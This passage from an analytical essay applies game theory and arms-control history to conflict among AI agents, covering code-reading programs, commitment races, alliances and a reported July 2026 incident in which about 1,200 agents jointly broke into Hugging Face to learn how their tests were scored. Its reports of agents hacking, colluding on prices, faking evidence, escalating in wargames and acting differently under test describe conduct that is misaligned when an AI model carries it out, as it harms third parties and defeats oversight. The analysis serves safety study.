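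Deadlines made a large difference. In the nine games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In the 12 games with one, it won six of its eight against other models, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of an all-out strike. Its rivals had learned to expect restraint and were unprepared when it struck just before time ran out. All three all-out wars occurred in games with deadlines. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular crisis stories, so he couldn't fully separate the two effects.

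An agent under attack that expects to lose its access in 30 seconds has a deadline, even if nobody set one, and it may behave much less cautiously than it did in ordinary tests.

Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model made a concession in any game, even a symbolic one. The most conciliatory thing any model did was return to its starting position.

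Payne also found that mutual belief in each other's threats could speed up escalation instead of preventing it. Two copies of Claude, each of which found the other highly credible, began using nuclear weapons in the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going past nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, crossed the nuclear threshold in the first turn. These results are thin evidence for a general rule, because each pairing played only one game and the scenarios differed. In the Claude game, one side read in its instructions that its opportunity might not come again.

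All these models played characters in a war story, and some were told to take risks, so the results don't show how often agents would escalate on a shared cluster. The accidents are more useful, because an agent's real actions can also go wrong after it decides on them.

### What speed makes easier

Agents that can attack faster can also check faster whether a threat is real. Within a few seconds, an agent that sees a suspicious change of permissions could ask its neighbour about it, compare both sides' logs and ask a third agent what it saw. President Kennedy's advisers talked for 43 hours during the Cuban missile crisis, or about 260,000 words by Payne's count. An agent writing 100 words a second would produce that many in 43 minutes. But more words don't guarantee better judgement. The models in Payne's simulations wrote about three times as many words in total as Kennedy's advisers spoke,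 and still escalated.

Schwartz and Horowitz note that AI could also make warning systems more accurate, which would reduce false alarms and give leaders more time to think. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that very capable AI might help monitor arms agreements and let countries make binding commitments. But they expect an AI race to leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

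Fast agents can also settle a conflict before most people would hear of it. In Anthropic's server experiment, most of the newer agents did so within two hours. But a truce comes too late if the agents have already done irreversible damage, which is another reason to limit what an agent may do on its own authority.

A principal can give an agent limited permission to retaliate. Blycha and colleagues propose attaching legal terms to each agent that a computer checks whenever the agent acts, so that judgements made in advance still apply at machine speed. Such terms might allow an agent to block an attacker but not to delete anything, require evidence from two independent sources, and let the principal withdraw the permission at any time. The checks would also have to survive the attack, since an attacker that could alter them could turn the agent against a third party.

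The case for standing permission is weakest for an agent that can survive an attack. If a backup cuts the loss from $1 million to $100,000, permission to retaliate saves the principal only $40 a year in the earlier example, while the risk of a mistake still costs $200. The principal does better to refuse permission, restore the agent in the morning and then decide what to do. It may still want to grant permission for the hours before an auction closes or a contract is due, when a restored agent would come back too late.

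## Agents that can predict or inspect one another

An agent that knows its neighbour will not attack has no reason to strike out of fear. AI agents may come closer to this knowledge than governments can, but each also has to worry about what the other knows.

In the section on striking first, lasting peace is worth 10, a surprise attack 9, a simultaneous fight 4 and being struck while waiting 2. With these payoffs, an agent strikes if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than one third. Suppose that agents A and B inspect each other, and each correctly concludes that the other wants peace. But B thinks there is a 40% chance that A's inspection failed and that A will strike to be safe. So B strikes, and if A foresees this, A strikes too.

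A shared log could have prevented this fight if it had shown that both inspections succeeded and each agent had known the other was reading it. Better prediction removes fear when it gives the two sides shared knowledge that neither will strike. Fear can remain when each side predicts well but doubts that the other does.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists study an extreme form of inspection, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player would gain by replacing their own. His example, applied to strikes, is a program that holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own and strikes otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither strikes. A player who submits anything else gets struck,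 so peace is stable even in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's result that programs able to read one another's source code can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could still get if all the others did their worst to it. These outcomes include very unequal deals. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld describes one in which one player always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The exploited player accepts this because if it submitted any other program, its opponent would always defect.

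War is also still possible when agents can read each other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise remains an equilibrium under this transparency. If a rival's program always strikes, an agent can do no better than to strike too.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". If agents that can disarm each other used such programs, a routine software update at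 one company could start a conflict between them.

### Asking for proof

Barasz and colleagues proposed a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its rival will hold back against it. If it finds one, it holds back, and otherwise it strikes. Two such programs seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, gets them out. If a logical system can prove that "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then the system can also prove the statement. The argument goes like this:

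1. Take the statement "both agents hold back".
2. If it had a proof, each agent could find a proof that the other holds back.
3. Each agent would then hold back, because its code tells it to, and the statement would be true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof. Both agents find it and hold back.

The two programs don't have to match and can even be written in different programming languages. Neither can be tricked into holding back against an attacker, as long as the logical system proves only true statements.

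The outcome depends on what the agent tries to prove. If two agents each hold back unless they can prove that the other will strike, both will strike. This happens even though the rule sounds more peaceful, and the rule resembles the usual justification for a preemptive strike. The five steps work just as well with "strike" in place of "hold back", so the agents can prove that both will strike. As Oesterheld explains to Filan, the logic treats the two moves as labels, regardless of which one is good.

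Duclaux and colleagues studied an agent that strikes unless it has proof that the other will be peaceful, and an agent that strikes only if it has proof that the other will attack. They proved that when the two meet, the first strikes and the second holds back, and they checked the proof by computer.

Barasz and colleagues designed a more ruthless version that holds back only if it can also prove that its rival would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore attacks agents that never fight back, which earns it a higher score in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that prefers peace to a successful attack would have no reason to add this condition.

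### Simulating the rival

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the behaviour of a large neural network, so proofs are of little use when the rival is one. Running the network is much easier, but if two agents each simulate the other before deciding, the simulated agents start simulating too, and the process never ends.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates its rival and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another. If ε is 10%, the chain ends after ten programs on average, because each program has a 10% chance of cooperating without simulating its rival. The other programs in the chain then copy that cooperation. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other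 player's last move.

In the strike game, a program that always strikes catches this simulating program off guard one time in ten. It therefore gets 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.5 on average, while its victim gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. These are the average payoffs to the agent choosing the row:

| | Rival runs the simulating program | Rival always strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the simulating program | 10 | 3.8 |
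| Always strike | 4.5 | 4 |

An agent that runs the simulating program loses only 0.2 if its rival is an attacker, while an agent that attacks a rival running the program loses 5.5. Always striking is therefore better only if the chance that the rival always strikes is above 5.5/5.7, or about 96%. When the agents can't read each other's code, that threshold is one third. Peace should also hold if the agents have slight private doubts about its value, because 5.5 is far more than 0.2.

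The program can keep the peace even when a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If a surprise attack were worth 12, always striking would yield an average of only 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.8, still less than the 10 from peace. Peace would be stable for any ε up to 75%. Without inspection, two agents with these payoffs would both strike, even if they had promised not to.

Different companies may well write different programs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that the simulating program and the program that demands proof of peace cooperate with each other. Neither gets along with the copies-only program. Here is how each program treats some simple rivals:

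| Program | Meets its own copy | Meets an agent that never strikes | Meets an agent that always strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | Holds back | Strikes | Strikes |
| Demands proof of peace | Holds back | Holds back | Strikes |
| Demands proof of attack | Strikes | Holds back | Strikes |
| Simulates (ε = 10%) | Holds back | Holds back | Strikes 90% of the time |

### What can go wrong

With three agents, each simulation may have to run two others. If ε, the chance that a simulation starts no others, is 10%, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process will probably never finish. Cooper and colleagues fixed this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, from which each program can work out how many levels of simulation remain. To use this method, rival agents would need a source of random numbers that they all trusted.

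Even two agents have limited computation, but the argument from Löb's theorem still works if each searches only for proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. The two limits don't have to match. A peaceful agent can still be hard to recognise, though. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that strikes only one specific opponent. To see that it is safe, any other agent has to prove that the program's own search will find nothing, and this proof may exceed the agent's length limit. If it does, the agent will strike a program that would have left it alone. Whether the proof is that long is an open problem in logic.

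In these games, neither agent can act until both programs have finished reading each other, but a real agent could strike while its rival was still running simulations. Lowering ε to 1% would leave fewer openings for an attacker that waits, but it would lengthen the chain of simulations to an average of 100.

The biggest doubt is whether the program an agent inspects is the one that will run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the possible equilibria are the same as in the game without inspection.

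The harm from secretly swapping an agent's code depends on the payoffs. If a surprise attack is worth 9 and peace is worth 10, an agent would lose by secretly replacing its code with code that attacks, so peace remains possible. If a surprise attack is worth 12, each agent gains 2 by swapping, so both swap and both strike. Secret swaps therefore do the most damage when a surprise attack is worth more than peace and agents need inspection to deter it. Hardware that certifies which code a machine is running would make a swap harder, if both sides trusted its maker.

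Testing a rival instead of reading its code has a similar weakness, because the rival can behave well on the tests and differently elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter cheating only if the rival can't distinguish them from real interactions.

In one simulation, eight programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma with partial information about each other. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program knew nothing about its rival, to 1, where it knew the rival's exact identity. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its rival was one it would want to cooperate with. When programs needed 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but all the simulated populations reached full cooperation at 0.48. The threshold was 0.14 for programs that needed 50% confidence, while those that needed certainty cooperated only with full transparency.

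If this holds more widely, a small increase in transparency may achieve nothing until agents pass some threshold. But the result comes from a small set of programs and assumes one answer to the open problem about proof length. Under the other answer, agents still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no single sharp threshold.

### Language models as readers of code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models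 would probably do better.

An agent that reads its rivals' programs with 88% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the rivals it flags as hostile. Suppose that 5 of 100 rivals would strike and that the agent misreads 12% of programs of either kind. It will flag about 4 of the 5 attackers, but also about 11 of the 95 peaceful rivals. Only about 28% of the flagged rivals are hostile, which is below the threshold of one third, so the agent should hold back even when the code looks threatening. If it attacks every rival it flags, it will start about 11 needless fights.

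Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play repeated games, after reading the program their opponent had used in the previous round. Only the agents instructed to deceive where it helped often wrote code designed to mislead a reader, and they didn't score much better than their opponents. After the first round, the programs mostly stopped reading each other's code, and the agents learned more from how their rivals had behaved.

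Human programmers have also struggled to write programs that reliably read one another's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), reading code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. In a conversation with Filan, Oesterheld recalled that programs in an early tournament looked for particular words in each other's code, and he thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway. An AI agent planning an attack could likewise fill its code with peaceful comments.

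*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* lets players write their strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model then interprets. This is closer than program code to how principals instruct agents today. Two agents whose instructions both contain a clause like "cooperate with anyone who would cooperate with you" could recognise each other as cooperators without sharing any code. They would still have to trust that the published instructions were the real ones.

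Better reasoning doesn't guarantee restraint, either. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* also describes tests, apparently those in *CoopEval* (2026), in which models that reasoned better defected more readily in games played only once.

### Inspection can show where to strike

An agent that opens its systems to prove it is peaceful may also reveal where its backups are and which passwords protect them. States have the same problem with arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. When no level of monitoring does both, the two sides keep arming, even though both would save money by stopping.

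Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbour will strike. This is below the threshold of one third, so it holds back. The two then let each other inspect everything, and the agent's estimate falls to 10%. But both now know each other's weak points, so a surprise attack is worth 9.8 instead of 9, and the victim gets 0 instead of 2. The threshold falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 4), or about 5%, so the agent now has a reason to strike even though it thinks its neighbour is less likely to attack.

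AI agents can separate some information about their intentions from information about their weaknesses more easily than states can. An agent could publish the rule by which it decides to attack and keep its network layout secret. Or a neutral machine could run both agents' programs and report only whether each one refrained from attacking. But proving that an agent uses its published rule may require showing the system the rule runs on, which would again expose information useful to an attacker.

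Vaynman, in a 2026 book on arms control, finds that uncertainty caused by political change inside a rival state, such as a new leader, can lead states to agree to inspections they would otherwise refuse. States that had relied on informal understandings add light monitoring, while those that had expected deception risk agreeing to intrusive checks. A new model or a new owner creates similar uncertainty about an agent, so either change might be a good time to propose inspections.

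Inspection can also reveal plans that look worse than they are. An agent with permission to retaliate has attack code ready, and an inspector that can't tell what triggers it may mistake it for a planned first strike. When the plan is to attack, an accurate prediction makes the fight start sooner. If agent A learns that agent B will strike at noon, A does best to strike just before noon. If B can predict that, it will strike earlier still, and so on, back to the first moment either can act. In Payne's simulations, too, two copies of Claude believed each other's threats and escalated quickly.

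### Commitment races

Agents that can predict one another can also gain by committing first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that choose the best option available, even if someone's past bad behaviour created the situation. Such an agent gives in to a rival that has already made giving in the best choice. A rival that foresees this has a reason to commit as soon as possible, and so does the agent.

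In Chicken, with the payoffs from the first section, an agent gets 4 if it strikes while its rival yields, 3 if both hold back, 2 if it yields while its rival strikes, and 1 if both strike. Suppose it can publicly bind itself to strike, and *c* is the chance that its rival has just done the same. On average, it gets 4(1 − *c*) + *c* if it binds itself and 3(1 − *c*) + 2*c* if it stays flexible, so binding itself is better whenever *c* is below one half. Each agent therefore commits if it thinks its rival probably hasn't yet done so, and if both think this, they fight.

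The simulating program is also a commitment, but a conditional one. An agent that has bound itself to strike gets only 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 against this program, so it would have done better to hold back. That low payoff deters a rival only if the rival reads the program before committing. Some agents may refuse to read anything until they have committed, so that nothing they learn can be used to pressure them.

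An online essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, recommended this refusal as a solution for superintelligent AI (ASI). In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now defends only the narrower claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. For example, if two agents had each committed to taking 55 of 100 processors, a rule that left the ten disputed ones idle would do far less damage than a fight.

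A delay before commitments become binding could also help, because agents that saw a clash coming could back out. But each agent would then want a reputation for never backing out.

### Copies of the same agent

Two copies of one agent may be able to predict each other without inspection. Because they reason the same way, an agent that strikes should expect its copy to strike too. Barasz and colleagues trace this idea to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that rational players who know that the others are rational should cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Douglas Hofstadter called this way of reasoning "superrationality".

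Suppose an agent faces a copy of itself that makes the same choice with probability *r*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the agent's expected payoff is 3*r* + (1 − *r*) if it holds back and 2*r* + 4(1 − *r*) if it strikes, so holding back looks better if *r* is above 75%. Many decision theorists reject this calculation because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, and the agent gets more by striking whatever the copy does.

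The strike game avoids this dispute because holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back. The agent only has to treat its own inclination as evidence about its copy's. If it is inclined to hold back, its copy probably is too, so it can safely hold back. But if it is inclined to strike, it has just as much evidence that its copy is about to strike, and so has good reason to strike.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) extends the case for cooperation between identical agents to agents that are merely similar, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. An agent that relies on such signals is open to attack by one that fakes them.

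In one experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents running the same model and started at the same time created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, the researchers asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. The shop agents that colluded on prices kept colluding without any private channel by matching each other's public listings to the penny.

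Although they could talk to each other, similar agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their overall rewards. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

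Similar agents are also more likely to raise false alarms at the same time. Suppose that 100 agents see a misleading log entry, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for an attack and striking. If their errors are independent, about five strike, and the rest may be able to contain the damage. If the agents are identical and see the same information, there is a 95% chance that none strikes and a 5% chance that all do.

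Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. That should make simultaneous failures rarer, but it also gives an agent less reason to assume its neighbour will reason as it does.

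## Alliances among many agents

When there are more than two agents, an attack's success can depend on whether the others help the victim, help the attacker, or wait for the two to weaken each other. In Chupilkin's game, adding a third agent made war more common, though the agents had no way to agree on an alliance.

### Whom to side with

Suppose agents A, B and C share a cluster. A has 40 processors and the others have 30 each, and the side with more processors always wins and takes what the loser had. If A attacks B and C stays out, A ends up with 70 and can take C's next. C therefore has a reason to side with B, because together they have 60 processors to A's 40.

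*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) starts from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's theory that anarchy generally pushes states to balance against the strongest state in order to survive. Stephen Walt, another political scientist, thought that states balance against whichever state threatens them most. In his view, threat depends on a state's strength, but also on how near it is, how well it can attack and what others think it intends. For AI agents, nearness would mean shared access. A small agent with administrator rights on the same cluster and a history of cancelling logins might alarm its neighbours more than a huge agent on a separate network.

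C could also join A. If they beat B and split its processors equally, C gains 15 at once. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, notes that scholars have traditionally expected states to balance against the stronger side, while policymakers have often expected them to join it. C would then face A alone, with 45 processors against A's 55, but it may not care what A does tomorrow if its own job finishes tonight. Agents with short tasks could therefore be more willing than states to help an aggressor.

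### Abandoned or dragged in

An ally can fail to help, or it can start a fight and expect help. Glenn Snyder (a different Snyder from Christensen's co-author) calls these dangers abandonment and entrapment in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). In his model, no state is aggressive, but none can be sure that the others aren't, and there is no time to form an alliance once a war has begun. So they all form alliances in peacetime. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the rival blocs leave every state worse off than if none had taken sides.

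A firm promise of help deters opponents, but it may also embolden the ally. A vague promise gives a state more influence over its ally, which can't be sure of help if it behaves recklessly. But the ally may look for a more reliable partner, and the opponent may decide that nobody will defend the ally.

Britain faced this problem before 1914. Its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, realised that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were frightening Germany, but he feared losing the friendship of both if he tried to reassure Germany. His warning to Germany in the final crisis that Britain couldn't stay neutral came too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether a clear statement either way would have prevented the war.

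Entrapment gets worse as alliances multiply. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of starting a fight. An agent that has promised to join ten allies in any fight has about a 1.1% chance a year of being in one. If each of those allies has made the same promise to ten others, and every agent keeps its promises, the chance is about 10.5%.

### Chain gangs and passed bucks

Waltz thought that states in a world of several roughly equal powers tend to make two opposite mistakes. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because its own security depends on the ally. In buck-passing, each state leaves it to others to stop an aggressor. A superpower that faces only one other superpower has less reason to make either mistake, since it doesn't need small allies to survive and can't expect them to stop its rival.

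According to Christensen and Snyder, the mistake to expect depends on whether leaders think attack or defence has the advantage. If an ally could fall within weeks, the others have to help immediately and in full. If it can probably hold out, they can wait, and may even hope that the attacker will exhaust itself.

Before 1914, Europe's leaders expected quick victories. Germany's war plan was to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia, so a war in eastern Europe would immediately spread to the west. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia at first, which made Germany depend more on Austria-Hungary. In the late 1930s, leaders who remembered the trenches expected conquest to be slow. Britain, France and the Soviet Union each tried to leave Hitler to the others.

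As Jervis pointed out, leaders in 1914 overestimated the strength of attack. In the late 1930s they made the opposite mistake. Christensen and Snyder suggest that people generalised from the last big war, and that before 1914 civilians had less control over generals, who tend to prefer attacking.

By this reasoning, good backups should make agents less likely to chain-gang, because a neighbour that can restore itself doesn't need rescuing within a second. But backups might encourage buck-passing. If every bystander assumes that the victim will recover, an aggressor can take its neighbours' contracts one by one without facing more than one opponent at a time.

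Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that 1914 isn't an example of it causing a war. According to that logic, a warlike state realises that its peaceful ally will have to fight, so it acts recklessly and drags the ally into war. Tierney objects that the peaceful ally can often see this coming and threaten to stay out. In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder reply that they were explaining why the war spread across Europe, not why it began.

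Their own evidence also shows allies choosing to bind themselves to each other. In 1912, some French officials thought it would be good for a war to start in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to take part. Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. Germany gave Austria-Hungary a similar "blank cheque" in July 1914, and Zagare's *After Sarajevo* uses a game model to explain why Germany would let a weaker power control part of its foreign policy. 1914 is therefore better evidence that tight alliances can spread a war than that they draw unwilling states into one.

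### How one attack spreads

The wording of a pledge can determine how far a fight spreads. In this diagram, a dash is a pledge of mutual defence and the arrow is an attack:

E – C – A → B – D – F

Suppose that each agent has promised to strike anyone who strikes its ally:

1. A strikes B.
2. D, B's ally, strikes A.
3. C, A's ally, strikes D.
4. F, D's ally, strikes C.
5. E, C's ally, strikes F.

All six agents are now fighting, although four of them had no quarrel with anyone. The pledges sound defensive, but each act of help counts as a new attack and triggers the next pledge.

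Now suppose that each agent has promised to help its ally only if the other side started the fight. D still helps B, but C has no obligation to help A, which struck first, so the fight stops at three agents. This outcome depends on C knowing who started the fight. If C's logs record only D's strike on A, C may conclude that D was the aggressor and strike it. F then helps D, and five of the six agents are fighting.

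Chassang and Padró i Miquel show why a pledge to protect only victims of attack is safer than a shield that also protects aggressors. The pledge makes being attacked less harmful without making an attack more rewarding. They give NATO as a prominent example of such a pledge.

The original payoffs from the section on striking first show the difference. Lasting peace is worth 10, a surprise attack 9, a simultaneous fight 4 and being struck while waiting 2. Suppose that only B has an ally, whose help is worth 1.5 to B over the whole fight and costs A the same amount:

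| | No ally | Ally helps only if A strikes first | Ally always helps B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's loss from attacking a peaceful A | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A's loss from attacking a peaceful B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B's saving from striking when A strikes | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A's saving from striking when B strikes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With slight doubt | War | Peace is possible | War |

In the middle column, peace passes the test for unequal agents, since 1 × 2.5 is more than 0.5 × 2. In the last column, a surprise attack is worth 10.5 to B, more than peace, so B would attack even if it trusted A completely.

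If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, a pledge to defend only one of them doesn't make peace easier, because the protected side is as tempted to attack as before. The pledge helps only by reducing fear. If the ally can't tell who attacked first, the pledge becomes as risky as a shield. Chassang and Padró i Miquel say this has been a concern in relations between the United States and Taiwan, and note that a 1979 American law deliberately left out a promise of collective defence.

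The ally in this model always keeps its promise and isn't a player. A real ally might decide that helping isn't worth it, which is the problem Glenn Snyder called abandonment.

### The three-way duel

Sometimes a weak agent does best by staying out of a fight. In a puzzle by David Silverman, reprinted in Futility Closet (2010), three people with pistols take turns shooting until only one is alive. The weak shot hits one time in three, the good shot two times in three, and the perfect shot every time. They fire in that order, and the weak shot has to choose a target.

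If he fires into the air, the good shot aims at the perfect shot, who would otherwise kill him next. Two times in three he hits, and the weak shot then fires first in a duel against the good shot. The weak shot's chance of winning that duel is 3/7. He hits at once with probability 1/3, and if both miss (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9) they start again, so his chance is (1/3)/(1 − 2/9). One time in three, the good shot misses and the perfect shot kills him. The weak shot then has a single try at the perfect shot, with a chance of 1/3. His total chance is

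2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%

If he aims at the perfect shot instead, he misses two times in three and is in the same position as if he had fired into the air. If he hits, the good shot fires at him first, and he wins only 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7 of the time. His total chance falls to

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 31%

Aiming at the good shot lowers his chance of survival further, to about 26%, because if he hits, the perfect shot then kills him. If he misses on purpose, he is more likely to survive than either the good shot (38%) or the perfect shot (22%).

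Silverman asked whether the truel puzzle had a lesson for international relations. It shows why buck-passing can be tempting and why obvious strength can be dangerous. In Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, the players choose their own hit rates, one after another, before playing a version of the game in which chance decides who fires next. The first player does best by choosing only 50%. An agent in this position might avoid building up its strength, or hide the strength it has.

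But the weakest player's advantage depends on the rules. If the next shooter is chosen at random, he should fire at the strongest player instead of into the air, because somebody may fire at him before he gets another turn. With hit rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, the weakest player still has the best chance of winning, at 37%.

The duellists also keep the same weapons throughout, whereas an agent that defeats a rival may take over its processors. Suppose that each shooter takes the weapon of anyone he hits, along with its hit rate. If the weak shot fires into the air, his chance of winning is 1/3, because he will face a perfect shot whoever wins the first fight. His chance is also exactly 1/3 if he aims at the perfect shot, so waiting no longer helps him.

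The puzzle also allows only one survivor and rules out alliances. If the weak shot and the good shot both aimed at the perfect shot and kept a promise to spare each other afterwards, the weak shot would survive about 85% of the time and the good shot about 78%. But once the perfect shot is dead, whichever of them fires next has a reason to break the promise if only the last survivor gets the prize.

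### Alliances formed in seconds

Glenn Snyder assumes that nobody can form an alliance after a war starts, which he says has been true only since about 1870. Earlier wars were slower, so states had less need to take sides in peacetime. Agents might be able to wait too. If an attack takes an hour and finding an ally takes five seconds, they can do without standing alliances and the rival blocs that come with them. But if a disarming strike takes half a second, they would need to form alliances in advance, as the European powers did before 1914.

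Aggressors can also find partners in seconds. Suppose three equally strong agents are dividing 90 processors, and any two can force a split on the third. A and B agree to take 45 each. C then offers B 60 to change sides, keeping 30 for itself. A, left with nothing, offers C 45. The bargaining could go on forever, because every split leaves some pair with at most 60 between them, and that pair could take all 90. Governments might need months for each change of partner, but agents could repeat the whole cycle many times an hour. No split can last unless breaking an agreement carries a penalty.

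Agents can write their pledges into code that carries them out automatically, so an ally can't back out. As with automatic retaliation, mistakes then spread without anyone stopping to think. But a published program might solve part of Grey's problem. It could commit an ally to defend B if B is struck first and to stay out if B strikes first. Since A and B could both read it, the pledge would deter A from attacking and discourage B from striking first. An attacker's best reply would be to provoke B into striking first, or to fake the evidence, as some agents did in Anthropic's server experiment.

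Copies of one model needn't take the same side if they work for different principals, but other agents may still expect them to, and so band together against them preemptively. Copies also make poor defenders of one another because they tend to share flaws. An ally that runs different software may be more useful, though harder to predict.

Two agents can also merge, so that a single agent takes over both sets of credentials and jobs. Neither can then abandon the other or drag it into a fight. In the first example, if B and C merged, they would have 60 processors against A's 40. But A would have a reason to attack before the merger was complete, as in other cases where power is about to shift. Rival companies would also have to trust one agent with both their secrets, so mergers seem more likely within a company.

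*Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) gives a weak reason to think that merging may be safer than allying. Among the major powers from 1816 to 1965, wars were more likely when alliances clustered into two blocs, but wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states. These are correlations from only a few great powers.

### Joining an attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had formed something like an alliance within days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the 1,200 or so that found a shared message board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

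Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the test was scored. The agents weren't afraid of the company. On the day of the attack, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that a way in worked. This looks like Schweller's bandwagoning, since most agents joined once there was something to gain.

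Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Some agents did treat the others' participation as a reason to join. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, the table suggests that most agents mainly wanted information.

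Once the agents were working together, they did almost no buck-passing, and Wijk and colleagues saw none trying to free-ride on the others' work. The agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. Others recruited agents that were about to run out of time and pressed them to go through with such experiments. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important part in making them defer to one another. If so, agents trained this way may be more easily drawn into a fight than agents trained to work alone.

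The group also invented rules. Agents could ask others to hold off or veto a plan, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking signatures. Agents would need similar signatures to know who struck first, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

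Very few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. None told a person what was happening, and only a handful considered doing so, so no agent inside the group balanced against the attackers.

Anderson cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring systems for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It's unclear how much of the jump in participation came from agents copying one another, because they learned that the attack worked at about the same time they learned that others were joining.

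## Which dispositions survive competition

The proportions of aggressive, retaliating and yielding agents will change over time. If aggressive agents win more contracts, their principals will run more of them, and an agent that was once safe may no longer be safe among its new neighbours. Biologists study this process with models in which successful strategies spread even if no individual plans ahead or feels fear.

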